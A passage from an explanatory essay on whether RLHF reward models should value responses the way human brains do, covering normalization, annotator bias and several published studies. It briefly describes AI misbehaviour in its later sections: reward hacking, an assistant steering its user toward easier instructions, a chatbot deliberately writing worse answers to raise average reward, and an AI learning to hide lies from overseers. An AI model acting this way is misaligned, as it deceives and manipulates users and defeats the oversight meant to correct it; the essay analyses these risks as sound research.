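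Lessons about regret did not carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another task tired people out, and people's untrained choices were already fairly close to what the regret model predicts. Apart from the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged the driving results by eye. In a further experiment with chance events, rewording the question to encourage one model significantly shifted people's choices towards a different model.

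A similar approach might reduce the distortion in the pooled example. If every batch included the same very good and very poor responses, the range would stay the same, and so would the gap between any two responses. Nobody appears to have tested this with annotators. Juechems and colleagues found that people adapt to the comparisons they expect, so telling annotators about later comparisons could also help.

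### Asking raters for their reasons

A choice between two responses doesn't reveal which features mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* by asking people which of two mushrooms they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and which features were important. The reward model learns from both the overall and the feature-by-feature comparisons, with a setting that controls how much each counts.

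The method also assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant. If someone prefers one mushroom for its colour and shape, they should still prefer it after the two mushrooms swap weights, so the method adds the swapped pair to the training data. Three irrelevant features allow seven swaps, so one answer can produce seven extra comparisons.

This could directly counter a surface proxy. In the earlier example, the correct answer was longer in 80% of pairs, so the reward model learned to favour length. If annotators said that length was irrelevant, every pair could be copied with the lengths swapped. The correct answer would be longer in only 20% of the copies, so length would no longer predict the winner across the combined data.

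Peng and colleagues found that their method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards for mushrooms and flight bookings, and that it worked best when it used both the feature questions and the swaps. People did not find the extra questions significantly more effortful. But swapping the lengths of two real responses requires rewriting them, which can change other features. People also may not know why they chose as they did.

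The method fits the evidence that people and monkeys compare options one attribute at a time. But it assumes an option's total value is a weighted sum of separate features, so it would misjudge combinations such as jam and smoked fish. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size individually.

### Human-like similarity and new actions

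Most of these methods change how a model turns features into choices. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity as people do helps a model learn human values. For example, a robot that learns that stealing candy is wrong should also avoid other actions that people consider similar.

Suppose people rate the morality of stealing candy at 10 out of 100 and returning a lost wallet at 90. In a simplified version of the method, the learner predicts the rating of a new action by averaging these scores, weighting each by how similar its action is to the new one. If the new action is stealing a toy, weights of 0.9 for stealing candy and 0.1 for returning the wallet give a prediction of 18. Equal weights would give 50.

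Wynn and colleagues collected people's ratings of 50 actions and their judgments of how similar the actions were. They also took similarity judgments from a range of language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. The program learned from feedback on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. It chose more moral actions in both phases when the language model's similarity judgments were closer to people's.

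The researchers repeated the test with ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness. Human-like similarity helped with new actions for every kind except difficulty, where the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that how difficult an action seems depends more on the individual.

This is more direct evidence about generalization than a better fit to familiar choices, but the language models differed in many ways, and those with more human-like similarity judgments may simply have been better models. The researchers partly addressed this problem with simulations. When they added errors to an accurate set of similarities, performance fell steadily, and beyond some point the program would have done better to ignore similarity. In a mathematical analysis, they also found that errors about how new actions resemble familiar ones do more harm than errors about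 how familiar actions resemble each other.

The experiment used only 50 short descriptions of actions related to justice, rated by English speakers in the United States. It also tested a small learning program with fixed similarities, whereas training a reward model usually changes the network's internal representations. In a control test where the program had to learn the number of characters in each description, human-like similarity was no longer the best guide.

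## Whether a reward model should value as the brain does

Some methods that bring human psychology into reward learning imitate it, while others correct for it. KTO has a reference point in its training objective, but a developer who multiplies each score gap by the range of its batch is trying to remove an effect of the raters' psychology. Choosing between these approaches means deciding whether a reward model ought to value things as people do. The simplest argument that it should has two premises and a conclusion:

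1. People's choices come from context-dependent valuation.
2. A reward model should reproduce human valuation.
3. Therefore, a reward model's valuation should depend on context.

### What the premises mean

Good evidence shows that context affects people's choices, but researchers disagree about how. Range and divisive normalization make opposite predictions about the effect of adding a better third option, so a developer who wanted a reward model to value options as the brain does still wouldn't know which to build. Some of the effects may not come from valuation. If Wagner and colleagues are right that people tend to repeat earlier choices, a reward model that copied the resulting pattern would be copying that habit rather than how people value the options.

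"Context" can mean the task or the other options on offer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people usually know how to trade one value against another within a narrow task, such as correctness against verbosity in maths homework. They accept that a single score can work there, but expect it to generalize poorly to other tasks. An ordinary reward model can already adjust to the task because it reads the prompt. The argument is controversial only if it means that the score should also depend on the other responses on offer.

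The second premise is also ambiguous. Reproducing human valuation could mean predicting which response an annotator will mark as better, or representing what people would endorse on reflection. If the aim is prediction, a model should account for what else the annotator has read whenever that improves its predictions. But that doesn't mean the score used to train a chatbot should also depend on that reading, which may distort the annotator's judgment of a response without changing how good the response is.

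If a reward model is meant to represent what people would endorse, the fact that the brain values things in a certain way doesn't show that the model should too, because people would disown many context effects. People who preferred a symbol worth an average of 0.75 points to one worth 2.5 would presumably have switched if they had seen the averages. Other effects may deserve to count. For example, someone whose bonus is smaller than expected may be disappointed, and a good adviser would take that into account.

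*AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) lists many ways in which people value things, including through choices, desires, beliefs about what is good, and innate dispositions to find things rewarding. Butlin considers whether AI should learn these innate dispositions, or the innate reward function, since people acquire their other values from it. For example, we have to learn to value books and ice cream, but not food in general. Butlin requires that a life that scores highly on any such target be good for the person living it. A high-reward life would probably include good relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and skill if, as some researchers argue, progress in learning is itself rewarding.

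The most serious objection, which Butlin raises, is that people may not have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values through several systems, and each could have its own reward function. An AI might learn several functions and combine them, but someone would then have to decide how much weight each one gets. Normalized value fails Butlin's test more clearly, because making every alternative worse raises an option's normalized value without making anyone's life better.

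### Whether the reason for normalization carries over

Efficient coding justifies normalization in a neuron because its firing range is limited and noise obscures small differences. A reward model has a similar reason to normalize only if it has a similar problem, which could come from limited numerical precision, scarce labels or scores that reach a ceiling.

Many networks use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds each number by up to about 0.4%, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). Between 8 and 16, this format can represent only multiples of 0.0625. A score gap of that size corresponds to a 51.6% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, which is too close to even to matter much. Between 64 and 128, the steps are 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance. Scores could in principle be that large, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's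 scores doesn't change how they compare. But a developer can subtract a constant or calculate the final score with 32 bits, without making the score depend on other responses.

Rounding inside the network can cause larger errors. In the same paper, rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format changed its output scores by up to about one unit. A one-unit change in a reward score would turn an even preference into 73%, though the scores in the paper were not reward scores. Developers can avoid this by using more bits, whereas a neuron cannot extend its firing range.

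Scarce labels limit how accurately a reward model can estimate the gap between two responses' scores. If people prefer one response to the other 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, then 100 comparisons estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.23. Halving the error takes 400 comparisons. Normalizing the scores would not help, because it rescales the error along with the gap.

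But developers can choose which comparisons to collect. Comparing two evenly matched responses provides about 14 times as much information about the gap between their scores as comparing two responses four points apart, where almost everyone prefers the same one. A developer whose chatbot mostly writes good answers should therefore collect comparisons between good answers. This resembles a neuron adapting to the current range of rewards, but it changes the data, not the scoring rule.

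Scores that reach a ceiling are the closest parallel to a neuron's limited range. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models score translations either one at a time or in small groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top mark to 28–64% of translations, depending on the test set, when it scored them one at a time, and to 22–40% when it scored them in groups. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response gets the top mark.

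Scoring in groups also improved accuracy. The table shows how often each model scored an expert's translation above a machine's on the hardest test, which used idioms, slang and specialist terms. A tie counted as an error, so giving both translations the top mark lowered accuracy.

| Scorer | One at a time | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 82% |
| Trained generative reward model | 38% | 74% |
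| Bradley-Terry reward model | 59% | – |

The Bradley-Terry model did much worse than the models that scored in groups, even though its scores have no ceiling, so ceilings are probably not the whole problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that a plausible mistranslation is easier to notice beside a correct one. If so, the other responses help by providing evidence about quality, regardless of whether the range of scores is limited. The Bradley-Terry model also didn't reason in words before scoring, so this comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

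The efficient-coding argument also assumes that much of the noise enters after the rescaling. A reward model's errors are already in its score, so stretching the score stretches the errors too. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this for the division by the standard deviation in GRPO. If each reward is a true value plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, the divisor is roughly:

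$$\sigma_r \approx \sqrt{\text{Var}(\text{true values}) + \tau^2}$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 2, the divisor is 2.06 and the noise shrinks to 0.24. In a group of nearly equal responses, whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the divisor is 0.51 and the noise grows to 0.98, so nearly all of the training signal is noise. With a Bradley-Terry-style reward, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the chatbot's responses.

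### A mediocre answer in two settings

Designers of reward models could respond to the argument in at least four ways. They could copy the brain's normalization, treat it as a distortion and undo it, copy only the way people value new things, or infer nothing from the brain.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and an answer's quality is the percentage chance that following it works. Annotators see two batches of answers. The first has a mediocre answer with a quality of 50 and terrible ones at 10 and 20. The second has good answers at 70, 80 and 90. Later, the developer wants to compare the mediocre answer with the good ones.

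Range normalization gives the mediocre answer a value of 1 in its batch and the good answers values of 0, 0.5 and 1 in theirs. Annotators who remembered only these values would prefer the mediocre answer to the ones worth 70 and 80.

An ordinary reward model has a different problem. If nobody compared answers from different batches, the labels don't determine how the mediocre answer should rank against the good ones. The same is true of answers to different prompts. Zhao warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, and recommends checking a reward model's accuracy, calibration and effect on the system it trains.

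### Copying the normalization

The best argument for copying normalization is that limiting scores and comparing answers both seem to help in practice. Language models judged translations better when they scored them in groups. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limited the range of scores by passing them through a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A lower ceiling reduced reward hacking, in which a chatbot exploits errors in its reward. Centring the curve so that training began on its steepest part raised win rates.

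A neuron has to preserve differences between rewards despite its limited firing rate. Developers cap a reward model's scores for almost the opposite reason, to ignore differences between very high scores, which are often errors. A fixed curve can do this without making one response's score depend on another's.

Full range normalization would give the mediocre answer a score of 1 when grouped with the terrible answers and 0 when grouped with the good ones. A reward model that generalized as people do under this theory would widen the gap between the scores of two unchanged responses whenever the range around them narrowed. Its scores would be useful for choosing within a group but unreliable for comparing responses from different groups. If it also stored relative values the way people do, the mediocre answer would keep the score of 1 it got among the terrible answers and outrank two of the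 good ones.

A context-dependent reward also creates an incentive to change the context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that adds up its rewards across contexts and therefore persuades its user to give it easier instructions. Range-normalized scores could create a similar incentive. Four answers worth 70, 80, 85 and 90 have an average score of 0.56, but one worth 10 and three worth 50 have an average of 0.75. A chatbot rewarded for the average would score higher by writing three mediocre answers and one terrible one than by writing four good ones.

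Defenders can reply that the training algorithm can remove this incentive. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so the adjusted rewards always average zero and making one answer worse on purpose gains nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest addressing incentives to steer the user with a system that has preferences within each context but none between contexts. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build one at scale.

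### Undoing the distortion

A developer who sees normalization as a distortion would try to estimate what annotators would have chosen without it. The estimate can use the same labels and requires a good model of how annotators choose, but no view about what people ought to value. Knox and colleagues showed that a better model of the rater can improve the learned reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues improved it by influencing the raters instead.

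In the stain example, the mediocre answer's wins would count only as evidence that it is better than the terrible answers. A reward model that generalizes this way should give a response the same score whatever responses it is compared with, and its score gaps should not depend on whether the training batches covered a wide or narrow range of values. But no correction can rank the mediocre answer against the good ones without information that links the batches. A few comparisons between the answers worth 50 and 70 would provide it.

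The main objection is that we can't tell a person's values from their biases by looking at their choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out some absurd ones, such as that people try to frustrate their own preferences. In a less extreme case, annotators who choose inconsistently in a wide batch may be normalizing, or they may just be tired.

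Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that we should assume people make good use of limited time and computing power, which is called resource rationality. Efficient coding fits this approach because it predicts particular errors from a particular limit. A developer could test the theory by randomly placing the same pair of responses in batches with a wide or narrow range of values. If the batches took equal effort to read, tiredness should not depend on the range, so it would not explain a difference in how people judged the pair.

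A deeper objection is that there may be no underlying value to recover. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct preferences in three stages. They evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. If an annotator works out how much warmth is worth only while comparing two particular responses, they may have no preference about warmth outside that context.

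This objection matters less when one answer is better by every standard, since any sensible weighting ranks the answers the same way. If the good stain remedies are as clear and safe as the mediocre one, the developer can recover their order. But if the mediocre answer were much kinder, there might be no fact about which one the annotator really preferred.

### Copying how people value something new

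A reward model could also ignore the effects of context and copy only how people value things they have never encountered. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that this is possible because people value many things for the sake of other things they value. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if they have never had the chance to show it, because we know they value their health. An AI could make the same inference. Statistical patterns in past choices would be less useful for unprecedented events, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

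In de Font-Reaulx's simplified formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \Big(E[V(x_i) \mid o] - E[V(x_i) \mid \text{not } o]\Big)$$

Each $x_i$ is something that $o$ might affect, and $E$ is the average value the person expects. Suppose someone values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would lower their risk from 10% to 4%. The expected values are −4 with the vaccine and −10 without it, a difference of 6. If a sore arm is worth −1, the vaccination is worth 5. For someone already immune, it would be worth −1.

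de Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function hides this structure. It can represent that a person values both the vaccine and staying healthy, but not that they value the vaccine because it keeps them healthy. An ordinary reward model's score has the same limitation, although the network that produces it might represent the reason internally.

To apply the formula to the stain, we have to decide what "not $o$" means. Suppose it means getting no advice, removing the stain is worth 100, and the user has a 20% chance of removing it unaided. Subtracting this baseline of 20 lowers the mediocre answer's value from 50 to 30 and the best answer's from 90 to 70. These values don't depend on which answers appear together. But if "not $o$" means using the other answer on the screen, the mediocre answer is worth 50 − 10 = 40 when the other answer's original value is 10, and 50 − 90 = −40 when the other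 answer is the best one. A theory of instrumental value can therefore make an answer's value depend on the answers shown with it, unless the baseline stays fixed.

With a fixed baseline, the reward model should change an answer's score when it receives new information about the answer's consequences, but not when the answer is compared with a better one. It should also handle new combinations, such as two cleaning products that are safe separately but poisonous together.

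de Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience provides overwhelming support for the claim that the brain calculates expected values in a basic currency. Hayden and Niv's criticisms, and the evidence that monkeys compare drinks one attribute at a time, make this much less certain. But the argument can do without the claim. People can predict what a stranger would want from that person's other values, whether or not the brain stores those values on one scale.

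False beliefs are a harder problem. de Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because they think it harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. A reward model that copied people's reasoning exactly would also copy their mistakes about consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, aiming for what people would prefer if they were better informed. They add that this doesn't settle what to do when a person's values change for reasons other than learning or reflection.

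Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes a related distinction in *Reward Function Design*. The reward function supplies the signal that an agent learns from, while the value function is a learned prediction used to judge plans. A person may avoid an addictive drug because their value function rates it as bad, even though taking it would be strongly rewarding. So "value as the brain does" could mean that a reward model should resemble either function. In RLHF, the reward model serves as the reward function, but it is learned from examples, like a value function.

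Whether the reward signal itself generalizes affects how a reward model's mistakes spread. In Byrnes's example, evolution can build in a fear of seeing a big spider, but not a direct way to detect one that is nearby and out of sight. If the reward signal responds only to the sight of a spider, the learner may at first also fear hidden ones, but it will soon learn that nothing bad follows when it closes its eyes. If the reward signal also responds to hidden spiders, the fear lasts. A learned reward model generalizes in this second way. If it wrongly gives a mediocre answer a high score, the chatbot receives a real reward for writing it, and more training strengthens the mistake.

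The point about learned rewards applies to any system trained on the output of another network, so it doesn't depend on Byrnes's account of the brain, which is speculative, or on the AI he is concerned with, which doesn't exist yet. Stopping training early can limit the damage, but Byrnes thinks this is too crude on its own and creates other problems, such as goals that depend on the order in which the system learned things.

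### Inferring nothing from the brain

How people value things may not settle how a reward model should value them. A driving examiner should fail a dangerous driver even if the previous five were worse. If psychologists found that examiners are more lenient after a run of bad drivers, that would be no reason to change the standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a similar view, arguing that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected. They think RLHF already works this way to some extent, since developers usually ask annotators how helpful, harmless or truthful a response is, not which response they personally want. The labels are then evidence about the standard the reward model is meant to learn.

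On this view, the mediocre answer's score should depend on how well it meets the standard for household advice. It should stay the same whether the other answers are terrible or good, but change if the standard changes, for example if the user asks for a method that is safe for silk. When two answers are good in ways that can't be compared, the system should help the user choose without pretending that one is better.

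The strongest objection is that developers can't avoid human psychology, because they still have to learn the standard from human labels. That is true, but evidence about normalization can help them find errors in the labels without telling them what the reward model should aim for. A developer can therefore correct for the range of each batch without accepting that a reward model should value as the brain does. People may also disagree about the standard, and negotiation might not resolve this. Copying the brain wouldn't resolve it either, because annotators' brains also value things differently.

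Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives another reason not to expect too much from a human-like reward. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they think human values are "shards", or influences on decisions that past rewards created and particular situations activate. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. The person then tends to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

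In this theory, context determines which values are active rather than rescaling a single value. The theory also implies that a learner's values depend on its history and may not match the reward that shaped them, so even a reward model that scored the mediocre answer exactly as people do might produce a chatbot with different values. The important question for this theory is how the chatbot behaves in new situations after training.

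Critics of shard theory object that a more capable system might become more coherent, until a few goals override the rest. Supporters can reply that the theory allows for this, since some shards may plan and compete for control. That makes the theory harder to test, and more useful for describing current systems than for predicting very capable ones.

Every proposal except copying normalization implies that the mediocre answer's score should not depend on the answers around it. These proposals differ on what its score should be if it also contains an error that annotators missed, such as recommending a cleaner that slowly dissolves wool.

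| Proposal | Does the score depend on the other answers? | Does the missed error lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the normalization | Yes | No |
| Undo the distortion | No | Only if the model of the raters includes errors they miss |
| Copy how people value new things | Not with a fixed baseline | Only if it uses the facts instead of the annotators' beliefs |
| Infer nothing from the brain | Not unless the standard is comparative | Yes, if the standard includes accuracy |

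Byrnes describes a more serious version of the missed error. If a reward is based only on visible behaviour, punishing an AI for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught, so the AI may learn to hide its lies. Correcting for the range of each batch would not prevent this.
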